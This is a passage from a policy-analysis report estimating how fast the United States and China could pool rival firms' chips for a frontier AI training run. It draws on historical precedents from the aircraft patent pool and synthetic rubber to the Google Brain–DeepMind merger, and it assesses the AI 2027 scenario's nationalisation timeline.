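Matching jobs to chips is still difficult. The Beijing industry association complained that there was no national technical guidance for a common scheduling system, and that some jobs couldn't run in the west. For example, a program written for AI chips might be sent to a centre with only ordinary processors. Tom's Hardware notes that the platform may have to let customers choose between Nvidia and Huawei chips. Most would choose Nvidia, which would leave the Huawei centres as empty as before.

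Provinces also want their own schedulers. Chongqing's plan supports a western scheduling platform that would connect to other Chinese platforms, as well as a cluster of at least 10,000 chips in partnership with Xinjiang. Under the plan, the partnership would serve as a "token factory", running finished models cheaply and selling the text they produce. Jiangsu has set up a provincial data company, which helped write 江苏省数据局's *江苏省数据基础设施发展报告（2025年）* (2026), a report on the province's data infrastructure. A provincial platform can exchange small jobs with the national one and still decide which customers get its best chips, a decision Beijing would have to make in a pooled project.

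### Sending out small jobs and training one model

A marketplace can work well with a hundred unconnected data centres. If the Guizhou centre loses power, the animation studio's film is late, but nobody else is affected. A frontier training run, by contrast, needs its chips running at the same time, with compatible software, for about 100 days.

Matching SpaceX's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, would take every chip in 75 centres of the average size that Strider and SCSP counted. If each centre were available 99 percent of the time and failed independently, all 75 would be available together less than half the time. But a DiLoCo-style run could in principle continue without the missing sites.

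The scheduler would also have to guarantee reservations at every site for a training run. It currently sells spare hours, and an owner can take the chips back when a local hospital or university needs them. With guaranteed reservations, dozens of owners would have to turn away their regular customers for months.

The price of the lines would be a minor problem. A trillion-parameter run that used Google's 2026 version of DiLoCo would need about 56 gigabits per second at each site. At Hanso's price for a 1-gigabit line, that would cost 9 million yuan (about $1.3 million) a month per site. Seventy-five such connections would cost around $100 million a month, far less than the $13 billion to $28 billion it would cost to rent a million chips for 100 days at American prices. Providing that capacity at every site would be harder, because many western centres still have poor connections.

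The carriers could do this for their own centres more easily than anyone else because they own the fibre. So in one respect they could contribute more to a pooled run as network operators than as owners of chips. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that anyone had used the national network to train a frontier model across many sites. In August, Peng Cheng Laboratory was still working on its link between Shenzhen and Guizhou, which would connect only two places.

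The existing centres would be much more useful for work that doesn't require linking sites, such as generating training data and serving the finished model. A centre with 2,000 old Nvidia chips could do this work on its own. The national scheduler already has most of the functions needed, but the project would have to trust dozens of operators with copies of its model weights.

### Joining old sites or filling a new one

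The government could concentrate new chips much faster than it could collect old ones. Official capacity grew by about 1,400 exaflops in the year to June 2026, equivalent to nearly 120,000 H100s a month. If a national project received half of that, it would have the equivalent of Colossus 1 in a little over five months. It could take longer, because some of the new chips would be better suited to running models than training them. But the project could choose one chip family from the start and wouldn't need to link dozens of sites.

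A combined cluster would need a building with enough power, and many of the half-empty centres in the west have space that is unsuitable for AI servers. The limits in the rumoured guidance work out to 2.5 kilowatts per rack, while a single server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts. Operators would have to install new power equipment and cooling before they could use these rooms.

Newer sites in Inner Mongolia look more promising. DeepSeek and Z.ai are building data centres of a gigawatt or more around Ulanqab, about 350 kilometres from Beijing, according to Prensa Libre's *China construye grandes centros de datos lejos de Pekín*. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing, a gigawatt would power around 900,000 H100-equivalents, though fewer with Huawei's less efficient chips. If one of these data centres were ready, the wait for chips would largely determine when a run could start.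 If the government had to build one from scratch, that could take longer than connecting existing sites.

A compromise between these two approaches would be to join three or four large neighbouring centres, which would be much easier than joining 75 across the country. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had a presence in Inner Mongolia, according to Xinhua. Eastern Data, Western Computing has thus put many competitors' data centres in the same region, where fibre links between them can be short. But SpaceX had trouble linking its own sites over little more than 10 miles, so the project would still need new high-capacity connections and similar chips at each site.

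| Approach | What takes the most time | Who would have to give way |
|---|---|---|
| Joining many existing sites | Adapting the training software to different chips, improving connections and clearing out other customers | Local governments, the carriers, and companies that rent from them |
| Joining a few large neighbours | Building links between competitors' sites and moving their customers elsewhere | The site owners, probably including Huawei and the carriers |
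| Filling one new site | Getting power and chips to a finished building | Private companies waiting for chips, and provinces that wanted the site |

The first approach would require the most negotiation. A mayor who had borrowed to build a centre would want to know who would repay the loan if a national project used the chips for free. The central government could compensate the city, and a centre with few customers might welcome the project's use of its chips. The busiest centres would be the most reluctant, and they are also the most likely to have chips that a frontier lab wants.

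Filling a new site with chips would concentrate the losses on fewer and more powerful companies. Alibaba and ByteDance would receive fewer chips just as demand for their models was rising, and Huawei would lose much of its freedom to choose its customers. Beijing could reduce these losses by letting the companies run finished models in the carriers' older centres. Beijing would also have to choose a host province, and the others would lose investment they had hoped for. But officials could check deliveries to a single site more easily than they could check whether a hundred local operators had handed over their best chips.

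## How long did earlier poolings of rivals take?

Rivals have agreed to pool patents in less than two weeks, but they have usually needed five months to five years to produce anything together. The quickest cases involved a product that engineers already knew how to make, or organisations that already had the same owner. Most companies withheld the knowledge that gave them a competitive advantage.

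The table counts from the first firm commitment by a government, an industry or an owner.

| Case | Decision | Legal agreement | First joint work | First result | Time from decision to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft patent pool, United States | March 1917 | July 1917 | None, as firms built aircraft separately | American-built bomber reaches France, May 1918 | 14 months |
| Synthetic rubber, United States | December 1941 | December 1941 to September 1942 | Common recipe, March 1942 | Small plants, April 1942; large plants, March 1943 | 5 months; 16 months |
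| VLSI chip research, Japan | Mid-1975 | March 1976 | 1976 | Final results, March 1980 | Nearly 5 years |
| SEMATECH chip-manufacturing research, United States | March 1987 | August 1987 | 1988 | First wafers, early 1989; original goal, January 1993 | 2 years; 6 years |
| China Tower, phone masts | April 2014 | July 2014 | January 2015 | Carriers hand over existing masts, October 2015 | 18 months |
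| Train makers CSR and CNR, China | October 2014 | December 2014 | June 2015 | A single bidder for export orders, June 2015 | 7 months |
| Google Brain and DeepMind | April 2023 | None needed | Early 2023 | First Gemini model, December 2023 | 7.5 months |

### Aircraft patents in 1917

In early 1917 the owners of the Wright and Curtiss patents were still fighting over rights to the basic controls of an aeroplane, and any other manufacturer that built planes for the army risked a lawsuit. In March, a month before the United States entered the First World War, Congress set aside $1 million to buy or seize the patents. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* reports that Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed to a pool in June and immediately won government contracts worth millions of dollars. Other large manufacturers joined in July.

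The companies formed the Manufacturers Aircraft Association on 24 July to run the pool, which soon held nearly 200 patents, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*. Members could use all of them for a fee on each plane they built, initially $200. Nobody had to share drawings, tools or engineers. Even so, critics attacked the pool as a monopoly from the start, and the government filed an antitrust suit against it in 1965, according to SNAC's *Manufacturers Aircraft Association*.

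The pool removed a legal obstacle in under five months, but it didn't give firms the skills to build aircraft. According to Hush-Kit's *Those litigious men in their flying machines* (2020), American firms struggled even to make European planes under licence, because their production methods didn't suit designs that relied on skilled handwork. The first American-built DH-4, a British bomber design, reached France in May 1918. American squadrons first flew it in combat in August, three months before the war ended.

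### Synthetic rubber after Pearl Harbor

American companies began preparing to make synthetic rubber well before they pooled their patents. In August 1940, chemical, oil and rubber companies gave a federal committee preliminary plans for plants that could make 100,000 tons a year, according to the Library of Congress' *The Synthetic Rubber Project*. The government cancelled the large programme in early 1941 to save money and paid for four small plants instead.

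After the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, Japan cut off about 90 percent of America's natural rubber. Time reported that the American owners of synthetic-rubber patents pooled them on 19 December, largely because of "nudges" from the Justice Department. On 26 March 1942 the industry and the government agreed on a common recipe, and Firestone made the first bale a month later in one of four small plants. The plants made only about 2,200 tons that year, partly because they were short of butadiene, one of the recipe's two main ingredients.

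The large plants took almost a year longer. Union Carbide began building a butadiene plant at Institute, West Virginia, in April 1942 and started production in January 1943, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia. U.S. Rubber shipped the first rubber from the site on 31 March. Firestone opened a large plant in Louisiana at almost the same time, and Time's *RUBBER* reported that it was unclear which company had been first. In 1944 American plants made more than 700,000 tons of rubber.

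The companies started work before they had settled all the legal terms. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a critical study for a Senate subcommittee, dates the main butadiene agreement to 5 September 1942, five months after construction began at Institute. Standard Oil and the government argued over some German patents until 1943. The delay did little harm because the government owned the new plants and paid the companies their costs plus a fixed fee.

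But the same payments discouraged companies from learning from one another. For butadiene, the government paid a royalty of one-eighth of a cent per pound, which the producer had to share with the owners of any patents it used. A company that made a million pounds by its own process would keep the whole $1,250. If it switched to a competitor's cheaper process, it would owe the competitor some or all of that money and the government would get the savings, so the company would do better to keep its old process.

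Getting information that wasn't in a patent was harder still. Solo thought the exchange worked well enough among a few large tyre companies, which had a joint technical committee. For butadiene and styrene, the two main ingredients, companies had to send requests through one technical adviser, who worked part-time and also arbitrated their patent disputes. A company had to know that a competitor had the information and then justify its request. In February 1942 the Soviet Union, which had ten years of experience with large-scale production, offered to send experts and blueprints, but the adviser shelved the offer.

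The government praised the cooperation between companies in its own reports, while Solo thought the programme wasted scarce materials and gave companies little reason to improve their methods. Both may be right, in that the companies shared enough to make a lot of rubber quickly but not enough to find the best way of making it.

### Japan's joint chip laboratory

Rivals in Japan's VLSI project had to invent something together, which took much longer. VLSI, or very large-scale integration, means putting a very large number of transistors on one chip. In spring 1974, Japanese officials and executives received an anonymous document claiming that IBM would soon use such chips in its computers. In *超LSI国家プロジェクト*, a Japanese history of the project, 谷光 calls this document the project's direct cause.

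The government had already tried to make Japan's computer companies cooperate against IBM. In 1971 the trade ministry put six of them into three pairs, but the partners went on competing and shared little production or sales work. In 1975 leaders of the ruling party proposed a joint laboratory for chip research. Sakakibara, who interviewed participants, found in *From Imitation to Innovation* (1983) that the companies opposed the plan at first and joined largely to get government money.

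Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba started their research association on 10 March 1976. They took about half a year to agree on a laboratory site and about a year, including talks before the launch, to choose the research topics. The managing director, Masato Nebashi, recalled that the companies argued openly and did not hide their selfishness. The project cost about 70 billion yen over four years, of which the government paid 29 billion, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project*.

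About 100 researchers worked in the joint laboratory, most of them on loan from the five companies. Its manager chose them himself, and no team came entirely from one company. They worked on common problems, such as drawing finer lines on silicon and finding out how impurities affected it. The companies did the applied work, which was closer to products, in two separate groups of laboratories at their own sites. Sakakibara found that researchers in those laboratories exchanged much less information than those in the joint laboratory.

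Even in the joint laboratory, the researchers were cold to each other at first. Nebashi tried to win them over by drinking with them as often as he could and listening to their complaints. Their employers continued to assess their work, which reassured them that they still had careers there. All of them went back to their companies when the project ended.

By March 1980 the researchers had built three kinds of machine that used electron beams to draw lines no more than a micrometre wide. The association applied for more than 1,000 patents, but only 16 percent named inventors from different companies. The laboratory's manager claimed that Japan had caught up with IBM. He was not a neutral judge, but the Computer History Museum's *1978* also credits a follow-on phase with helping Japan take the lead in memory chips in the 1980s.

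The partners didn't form a lasting alliance. According to the National Academies, Japanese companies did almost no joint research in the rest of the 1980s. Fujimura's *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan* describes how the government launched many projects modelled on VLSI when the industry slumped in the 1990s. Japan's share of the world chip market kept falling, though the companies had many other problems.

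### Why SEMATECH changed its plan

American chipmakers set up SEMATECH in response to Japan's success. Their industry association approved the plan in March 1987, and 14 companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, had created the organisation by August. In December, Congress agreed to pay about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) mentions nearly $1 billion in federal money for a chip research project that was evidently SEMATECH.

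The members planned to develop better manufacturing methods in a shared factory. They opened one in Austin, Texas, in November 1988 and made their first wafers early the next year, using processes that IBM and AT&T had contributed. But a chipmaker's manufacturing process largely determined its costs, and the members didn't want to teach theirs to one another. By about 1990 they were spending much more of the money on helping American suppliers build better equipment. That work was easier to share because all the members bought such equipment and none depended on selling it.

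SEMATECH reached its original technical goal in January 1993, when it made chips with features of 0.35 micrometres using only American equipment. By then LSI Logic, Micron and Harris had left or were leaving, partly because they objected to its change of direction. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that membership cut companies' research spending by about 9 percent. This suggests that members avoided some duplicate work, but much less than they could have by merging their laboratories.

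### Phone masts and trains in China

China's three state carriers announced in April 2014 that they were discussing a joint company for phone masts, and that July they set up the company that became China Tower. It became responsible for new masts in January 2015. The carriers agreed in October 2015 to sell it their existing masts, but didn't settle the rent they would pay until July 2016. Despite their common owner, each carrier wanted a high price for its masts and a low rent afterwards, and a bad deal would have cost its private shareholders money.

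China Tower took over more than a million masts, along with shelters and some power equipment. The carriers kept their antennas, radio frequencies and customers, so they shared the masts but still competed for subscribers. China Mobile gave up the most, because it had the largest network and its competitors could now rent space on its former masts.

The merger of CSR and CNR was faster. The Chinese state had split a single train maker into these two companies in 2000 so that they would compete, but it later wanted to stop them undercutting each other for foreign orders. They suspended trading in their shares on 27 October 2014, published a merger plan on 30 December and became one company, CRRC, on 1 June 2015. CRRC could end the undercutting immediately because doing so required a single sales policy and no new technology.

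The merger did less to bring their engineers together, because the subsidiaries that designed and built trains kept their own factories and staff. China's state railway operator, their main customer, had already persuaded both companies to work on a common high-speed train. Each had a prototype ready on 30 June 2015, too soon for the merger to have made much difference. The trains entered service two years later, and trains from different factories could be coupled and run together. So a customer that bought nearly all the trains could get competitors to follow one technical standard without merging them.

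### Google's two AI labs

Google Brain and DeepMind are the closest precedent because they pooled AI researchers to train a frontier model. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 but ran it separately from its own lab, Brain, for nine years, and each lab developed its own large language models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders decided they could no longer sustain two separate efforts. The Information reported in March 2023 that the labs had already started working together on Gemini.

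Google announced the merger on 20 April 2023 and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge. It released the first Gemini models 230 days later, on 6 December. Gemini Ultra, the largest version, followed in February 2024. Joint work had begun before the merger was announced, so the full interval was longer than 230 days.

Google had removed most of the practical obstacles years before it merged Brain and DeepMind. Both labs used its TPUs and could write their models in JAX, so they didn't have to combine two software stacks. Nobody had to negotiate a price for DeepMind's code or compensate Brain for the chips it gave up. The staff still had to agree on a research plan and accept new managers, but Google could settle any dispute and owned the result either way.

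### What the fast cases had in common

A ready technical design probably mattered most for speed. Rubber companies already had a German recipe and four small plants, and Google's researchers had already trained several large language models. The VLSI researchers didn't know which methods would work, so they needed four years to test them. But the aircraft makers struggled even with ready designs from Europe, because American factories weren't used to building planes that way. A design is much more useful if its recipients have already made something similar with the same equipment.

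Guaranteed payment helped bring companies in. It let rubber companies build plants before they settled their royalties, and it gave Japanese chipmakers a reason to join a project they disliked. It didn't necessarily make the work faster. VLSI and SEMATECH both had years of government money, but their members still spent months arguing over what to do or keeping their best methods to themselves.

A single customer can settle some of these arguments, but this saves time only if the customer knows what to order. The government was the only important buyer of the first synthetic rubber, so it could insist on a common recipe, and China's railway operator could insist on a common train. The US Army was also the main customer for aircraft in 1917, but its under-resourced Signal Corps had struggled to develop a strong procurement plan, according to Hush-Kit.

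Common ownership made the decision easier for Google and the Chinese train makers, since nobody could refuse for long. It helped less when the owner wanted each business to keep its own accounts and profits. The Chinese government controlled all three carriers, yet they took 18 months to transfer their masts. Google owned both AI labs for nine years before it combined them. The rubber companies, which had separate owners, produced their first joint result sooner than any other group in the table.

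All of these projects except the two Chinese ones also had a frightening deadline or competitor, such as a war, IBM or ChatGPT. Fear alone wasn't enough, since Japan's computer companies already feared IBM in 1971, when their forced pairings failed. The VLSI project added money, an end date and a shared building. Sakakibara considers the building the most important reason for the project's success. His comparison with the companies' scattered laboratories supports this, but the joint laboratory also worked on less commercially sensitive problems.

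### How far these cases apply to AI

Patents and masts are much easier to transfer than research skill. A company can use a patent as soon as it has a licence, and a mast works the same way whoever owns it. The closest AI equivalent is renting chips, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1, where it started work within weeks. But researchers have little reason to share what they know with a colleague who may soon return to a competitor.

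The intervals also end at different kinds of milestones. Firestone's ends with its first bale of rubber, a small amount of a known product, while the VLSI interval ends with the completion of a research programme. The VLSI interval would be much shorter if it ended at the first useful experiment. The starting dates are uncertain because governments and executives often discuss a plan for months before they announce it.

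Google's 230 days are the best guide to how quickly two AI research groups can produce a model together, but they are only one case. Google was in a hurry, had plenty of chips and could give orders to both labs. Separate owners would have to agree on who led the project, who paid for it and who could sell the model, so they would probably take longer. They might save time by continuing one lab's existing training run instead of starting a new model.

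Successful projects are also better recorded than failures. Sakakibara gives the 1971 pairings only a short passage in a paper about the successful VLSI project. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, which he lists among those modelled on VLSI, ran for about ten years from 1982 and never produced the popular thinking machines its planners had hoped for. Other proposals ended before the companies signed anything, so they have no dates to put in a table. A typical attempt to pool rivals is therefore probably slower and less likely to work than the cases historians have written about.

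## How quickly could each country start one pooled frontier training run?

In an emergency, either country could probably start a pooled frontier run between three months and a little over a year after its leader asked for a plan. Under ordinary politics, it could take from six months to about two and a half years, if it happened at all. China would probably sign the order first, but the United States would probably need less time after that, because its companies already rent chips to one another and mostly use the same kind.

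### What counts as finishing

A government could claim success when it signs the order, when a rival's chips first do useful work for the lead lab, when the pooled run begins, or when that run produces a better model. One country might not reach all four first. American companies have already used rivals' chips without a government order, as Anthropic did at SpaceX's Colossus 1. China could sign an order quickly and still wait a year for a pooled run if the lead lab had to learn to train on Huawei's chips. China could also start its run first but end up with the weaker model, because it has less compute.

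Here, a pooled frontier run is one that uses chips from at least two competitors and is large enough to produce a better model than the country's own best. If China had to surpass the best American model instead, it would need longer and might not succeed.

### A schedule for a lead lab

Timing starts when the US president or China's top leader asks officials for a plan. The political decision stage ends when that leader chooses a lead lab and tells the other companies to supply it. Nobody has published timings for most of these stages, so the figures, given in months, are rough judgements based on the closest cases.

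| Stage | US, ordinary politics | China, ordinary politics | US, emergency | China, emergency | Can overlap with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political decision | 4–12 | 3–12 | 0.5–2 | 0.5–1 | Informal talks with companies |
| Legal authority | 1–6 | 0.5–2 | 0.5–3 | 0–1 | Technical planning |
| Moving customers off the chips | 1–4 | 2–9 | 0.5–2 | 1–5 | Vetting and porting |
| Vetting staff and securing sites | 2–8 | 1–3 | 1–3 | 1–2 | Moving customers and porting |
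| Porting code and linking sites | 1–6 | 2–12 | 1–4 | 2–8 | Moving customers and vetting |
| Trial runs | 1–4 | 1–5 | 1–4 | 1–5 | The end of porting, for small tests only |
| Full run, fine-tuning and tests | 4–7 | 4–7 | 4–7 | 4–7 | Nothing before it |

Moving customers, vetting and porting can happen at the same time, so only the slowest of the three adds to the total. In the slowest American case under ordinary politics, the decision takes 12 months, the legal work 6, vetting 8 and trial runs 4, so the run would begin after 30 months.

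**Political decision.** The White House's Super Intelligence Force gave itself 120 days just to work out how the government should handle AI, which suggests that deciding on something as drastic as pooling would take at least about four months. Talks can also go on for a long time without a decision. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in mid-2026 that senior officials had discussed buying stakes in major AI companies, but by December the government still hadn't announced a plan to combine them.

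China's leader doesn't need to persuade a legislature, but he may not see much reason to pool. Analysts at the American bank JPMorganChase think China is betting that widespread adoption will matter more than having the most capable model. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers what Beijing might do if a Chinese company built a counterpart to Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed governments in 2026. The government might let the company release it, give ministries and trusted companies access first, or keep it secret inside labs and ministries. None of these would require the company's rivals to hand over chips. The one-year upper limit for either country applies only if its leaders eventually agree to pool.

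An emergency could shorten this stage to weeks. Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue within two weeks of the Treasury's proposal, and American companies pooled their synthetic-rubber patents 12 days after Pearl Harbor.

**Legal authority.** US companies have up to three weeks to answer a priority order under the Defense Production Act (DPA), and the voluntary agreement used in the pandemic took about three months to set up. An estimate of six months allows for a court challenge or a lapse in the Act. The Chinese government could probably get the firms' signatures within weeks, and in a war it could requisition data centres as soon as the legislature's standing committee approved mobilisation.

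About four months is a reasonable upper limit for how long a cooperative American owner would need to move customers off its chips, since Google's lease with SpaceX was due to reach full size in that time. China has no comparable lease between leading labs. Its companies are short of chips and have often been slow to comply with unwelcome orders. The three state carriers took 18 months to transfer their phone masts, even though they had the same owner. Beijing could avoid much of this resistance by sending half of all new chips to one site, but at that rate it would take a little over five months to match SpaceX's Colossus 1.

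**Vetting staff and securing sites.** In early 2025 a US Top Secret clearance took about eight months, but officials could grant interim ones sooner. Estimates for China are mostly guesswork. Few of its frontier researchers are foreigners, and the government already tracks many of them through travel restrictions. Vetting them probably wouldn't take long, but securing dozens of data centres might.

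**Porting code and linking sites.** An American lab that already trains on Nvidia chips could move to a rival's Nvidia cluster in weeks, although linking that cluster to others could take months, as it did for SpaceX. Graylin and colleagues found that the chip shortage forces Chinese labs to spend engineering time adapting their models to domestic chips. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips suggests this can take a long time. Two months is plausible for a Chinese project that uses only Nvidia chips, but a year is more realistic if it depends on several kinds of domestic chips.

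An emergency wouldn't shorten the trial runs much because, as Berg and Ho point out, engineers can't do them all at once. A Chinese project might need an extra month if its chips were unfamiliar.

**The full run.** A 100-day run takes a little over three months, and the project then has to fine-tune and test the model. AI forecasters Kokotajlo and Lifland note that a few months often pass between a developer's internal results and the model's release, partly because of safety testing. A government that wanted the model only for its own use could skip some of the preparation for release.

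These figures all assume that the project uses existing buildings, and a new government site would take longer. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists supercomputers that the US Energy Department had announced with partner companies. One with 10,000 GPUs was due in 2026, but others weren't due until 2027 or 2028. Companies can build faster. SpaceX's xAI built Colossus 1 in about four months, although Berg and Ho say the industry would usually consider 16 months very impressive for a similar project. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that data-centre projects move faster in the US than in most other countries, but that limited grid capacity and slow permits threaten this advantage.

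### What a merger of all the teams would add

A merger needs more legal work, because the companies would have to agree on a price and get shareholders' approval, or the government would have to take them over under a new law. Under ordinary politics, this might take 6 to 18 months in the United States. It might take 6 to 12 months in China, since the train makers CSR and CNR needed seven months to merge even though the state controlled both. In an emergency, it might take 1 to 6 months in the United States, with compensation settled later, and 1 to 3 months in China.

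The merged teams would also have to choose managers, a codebase and a research plan, which they could do while others moved customers and vetted staff. Japan's VLSI partners took about a year to choose their research topics, while Google Brain and DeepMind released a model less than eight months after announcing their merger. In either country, these choices would probably take 3 to 12 months under ordinary politics. In an emergency they might take 2 to 6 months, since American rubber companies agreed on a common recipe with the government less than four months after Pearl Harbor.

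The next table adds up the stages for both designs. In it, the first rival's chips start work an estimated half a month to two months after the order in the United States, and half a month to three months after it in China. That would be enough time for a first batch to begin a simple job, such as generating training data.

| Design and conditions | Country | Order signed | First rival's chips at work | Pooled run begins | Better model |
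|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead lab, ordinary politics | US | 5–18 months | 5.5–20 | 8–30 | 12–37 |
| | China | 3.5–14 | 4–17 | 6.5–31 | 10.5–38 |
| Lead lab, emergency | US | 1–5 | 1.5–7 | 3–13 | 7–20 |
| | China | 0.5–2 | 1–5 | 3.5–15 | 7.5–22 |
| Full merger, ordinary politics | US | 10–30 | 10.5–32 | 14–46 | 18–53 |
| | China | 9–24 | 9.5–27 | 13–41 | 17–48 |
| Full merger, emergency | US | 1.5–8 | 2–10 | 4.5–18 | 8.5–25 |
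| | China | 1.5–4 | 2–7 | 4.5–17 | 8.5–24 |

Most real attempts would fall between the lowest totals, which require every stage to go well, and the highest, which require every stage to go badly. The two countries' ranges overlap so much that a difference of a month or two is not meaningful. The difference in where each country loses time is more reliable. In an emergency, with a lead lab, China might take up to two months to sign an order and then 3 to 13 months to start the run, while the United States might take up to five months to sign but only 2 to 8 months after that to start.

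Google's experience suggests that the shortest estimates for a merger are optimistic. The shortest estimate for an American emergency is seven months from a signed merger to a better model, slightly less than Google took. Google's two labs already shared an owner and a type of chip, so several rival companies would be very lucky to go faster.

An American company could skip the first two stages by renting a competitor's chips for a training run, and it would probably not need security clearances. If clearing and porting took one to six months and trial runs took one to four, the run could begin two to ten months after the companies agreed on a lease. This could be the quickest route in either country, but the owner would have to lease enough chips and promise not to take them back during the run.

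### The timeline in AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* appears to be the only published account that gives dates for the steps of pooling in both countries. Kokotajlo, Lifland and three colleagues wrote this fictional scenario in 2025, basing it partly on trends in computing and AI capability.

China moves first in the story. In the part that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, China's leader decides in mid-2026 to nationalise AI research. Companies start sharing information immediately, and over the next year their best researchers merge into a group led by the fictional company DeepCent. The group is already using almost half of China's AI compute in 2026, and over 80 percent of new chips go to a huge data centre at a nuclear power plant.

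The footnotes describe a more gradual process. Companies at first share only ideas, because they are busy finishing existing work. By the end of 2026 they share model weights and divide tasks among their data centres, so that one site might run pre-training while another generates data and a third runs experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the rest of China's compute runs services such as recommendation algorithms or is scattered among small clusters. By August 2027 in the story, "almost all" of the country's compute is working for DeepCent, although the figures in the accompanying footnote add up to only 75 percent.

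The American government acts later but much faster. In August 2027 it plans to use the DPA to give trailing companies' data centres to OpenBrain, the fictional leading lab. It pools them in only one of the story's two endings, according to a summary by AI Futures Project. In that ending, the president negotiates with the other companies in November, shuts down the advanced AI projects of the top five and has them sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20 to 50 percent. American companies have 70 percent in total, but the rest is in small clusters, in critical use or too hard to secure.

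In the scenario, the American takeover is quick because the chief executives agree to it. They don't sue, they accept token payments for their chips, and they and many of their staff join the project. Without their consent, according to the scenario, it would be a "huge political and legal nightmare". Earlier that year, OpenBrain's staff have only two months to get security clearances, and most receive expedited ones in time.

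The scenario's Chinese dates are plausible, though towards the fast end of the estimates above. Its companies take about six months to start dividing tasks and a year to merge. The estimates are that, once Beijing had decided to pool, a lead lab would take 3.5 to 19 months to start a run under ordinary politics, and a full merger would take 10 to 29 months to do so. The scenario's American consolidation takes no more than a month, which is probably too fast. Even in an emergency, passing a merger law and starting work on the first chips would probably take at least six weeks, and probably much longer if one company refused.

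### How the scenario has held up

Mid-2026 has passed without any public sign of the Chinese nationalisation in the story. The compute forecast was closer, at 3 million H100-equivalents in China by mid-2026, compared with an official total for June that works out at about 2.2 million. China therefore had much of the forecast compute, but its companies were still using it to compete with one another. This is some evidence that a lack of chips doesn't by itself make Beijing pool them.

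Before the year was over, Manifold's market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* gave a 9 percent chance to the prediction that the Communist Party would nationalise AI research. The market is small and uses play money, so the figure shows little more than that the prediction was unpopular.

The scenario's assumption that one American company leads also looks doubtful. When AI Futures Project graded its own predictions, a reader objected that no company was clearly in the lead any more, because each was ahead in different areas. If the reader is right, a president would find it harder to choose a lead lab than the scenario's president does, and the other companies would have a better argument against the choice.

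Outsiders might get some warning before Beijing changed course. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examined nine Chinese articles, discussions and videos about the scenario, and suggested that censorship patterns could hint at how the government thinks about a race to superintelligence. This would be hard to test, since censors can remove a post for many reasons.

Other researchers have written about a national project without estimating how long it would take to assemble. Berg and Ho estimate the gain in compute but assume ample political support. Barnett and Scher leave open how long it would take a country to build an AI data centre or reach a particular level of capability.

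### The case for each country being faster

China's main advantage is that its government can deal with most objections after the work has started. A company that wants to list its shares or import chips has good reason to agree to whatever officials propose, and its leading researchers can't easily emigrate. Officials could also direct new chips to one site, while an American president would have to outbid or override the companies that had ordered them. If the effort required a merger, this advantage might save China several months, because shareholders and state attorneys general could delay an American deal.

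The case for the United States being faster is that it could do the work that follows the order more quickly. Anthropic needed only weeks to start work at SpaceX's data centre, and Anthropic's software already runs on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. American sites are also much larger than Chinese ones, so a project could get a useful amount of compute from two or three owners. A Chinese project might have to combine dozens of sites or wait for new chips.

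One country's decision to pool would probably speed up the other's. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that if Washington treats frontier AI only as something to deny China, Beijing will see every tie between an American lab and its government as evidence of containment. If either country announced a pooled project, the other's leaders might treat it as an emergency. The second country could then skip most of its political delay and start its run a few months after the first, or even before it.

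### When pooling would slow a country down

Pooling could also set back the country that tried it. The lead lab's best engineers would have to spend months adapting code and training new colleagues instead of improving the next model. The other labs would lose staff and customers, and therefore some of the revenue that pays for new chips. If the project then failed, the country would have fewer strong labs than when it started.

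Pooling the five American developers' compute would be worthwhile only if it set OpenAI back by less than roughly 10 to 16 months, the time OpenAI would need to match the gain through its own growth. If its compute kept growing at the 2025 pace, OpenAI would need about ten months. Epoch AI calculates that the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres will grow 2.5-fold a year if it reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027. If compute grew only that fast, matching the gain would take about 16 months.

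A lead-lab project could probably stay within that limit. OpenAI's researchers could continue their normal work while lawyers negotiated and owners moved customers, so OpenAI wouldn't lose the full 8 to 30 months before the run. It would mainly lose the time its engineers spent on the new chips and sites. A full merger is riskier because it would interrupt the work of every team at once.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts China's frontier models two to three months behind America's, down from 12 to 14 months in earlier estimates. On those figures, an American merger that delayed the next model by four months could give China the lead until the merged team caught up. If China merged its labs while American companies kept competing, the same delay would leave it further behind. Companies in either country could limit the delay by sharing ideas first and finishing their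 current training runs, as the Chinese companies do in AI 2027.

### If one American lab has more compute than all of China

OpenAI may already be in this position. If forecasts of its growth are right, it will end 2026 with about twice as much compute as all of China can use. In the AI 2027 scenario, too, a pooled China has about half as much compute as OpenBrain and progresses about half as fast.

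The United States then wouldn't need to pool anything to train a larger model than China could by pooling. OpenAI could skip the steps involving the order, customers and vetting, and go straight to trial runs. If it started at the same time as a Chinese emergency project, it might have a better model in 5 to 11 months, while China would need 7.5 to 22 months. China could still sign an order and start a pooled run before the United States did. Washington would have less reason to pool, and a president who knew one company was already ahead of China might take longer to decide.

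However, compute alone doesn't determine which model is better. If Chinese labs are only two to three months behind, they have stayed close with far fewer chips, partly by learning from American models. A pooled Chinese effort with half of OpenAI's compute might produce a model as good as OpenAI's, or better in some areas. It would probably have more trouble serving that model to many users or running enough experiments to stay ahead.

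### If AI systems do the porting

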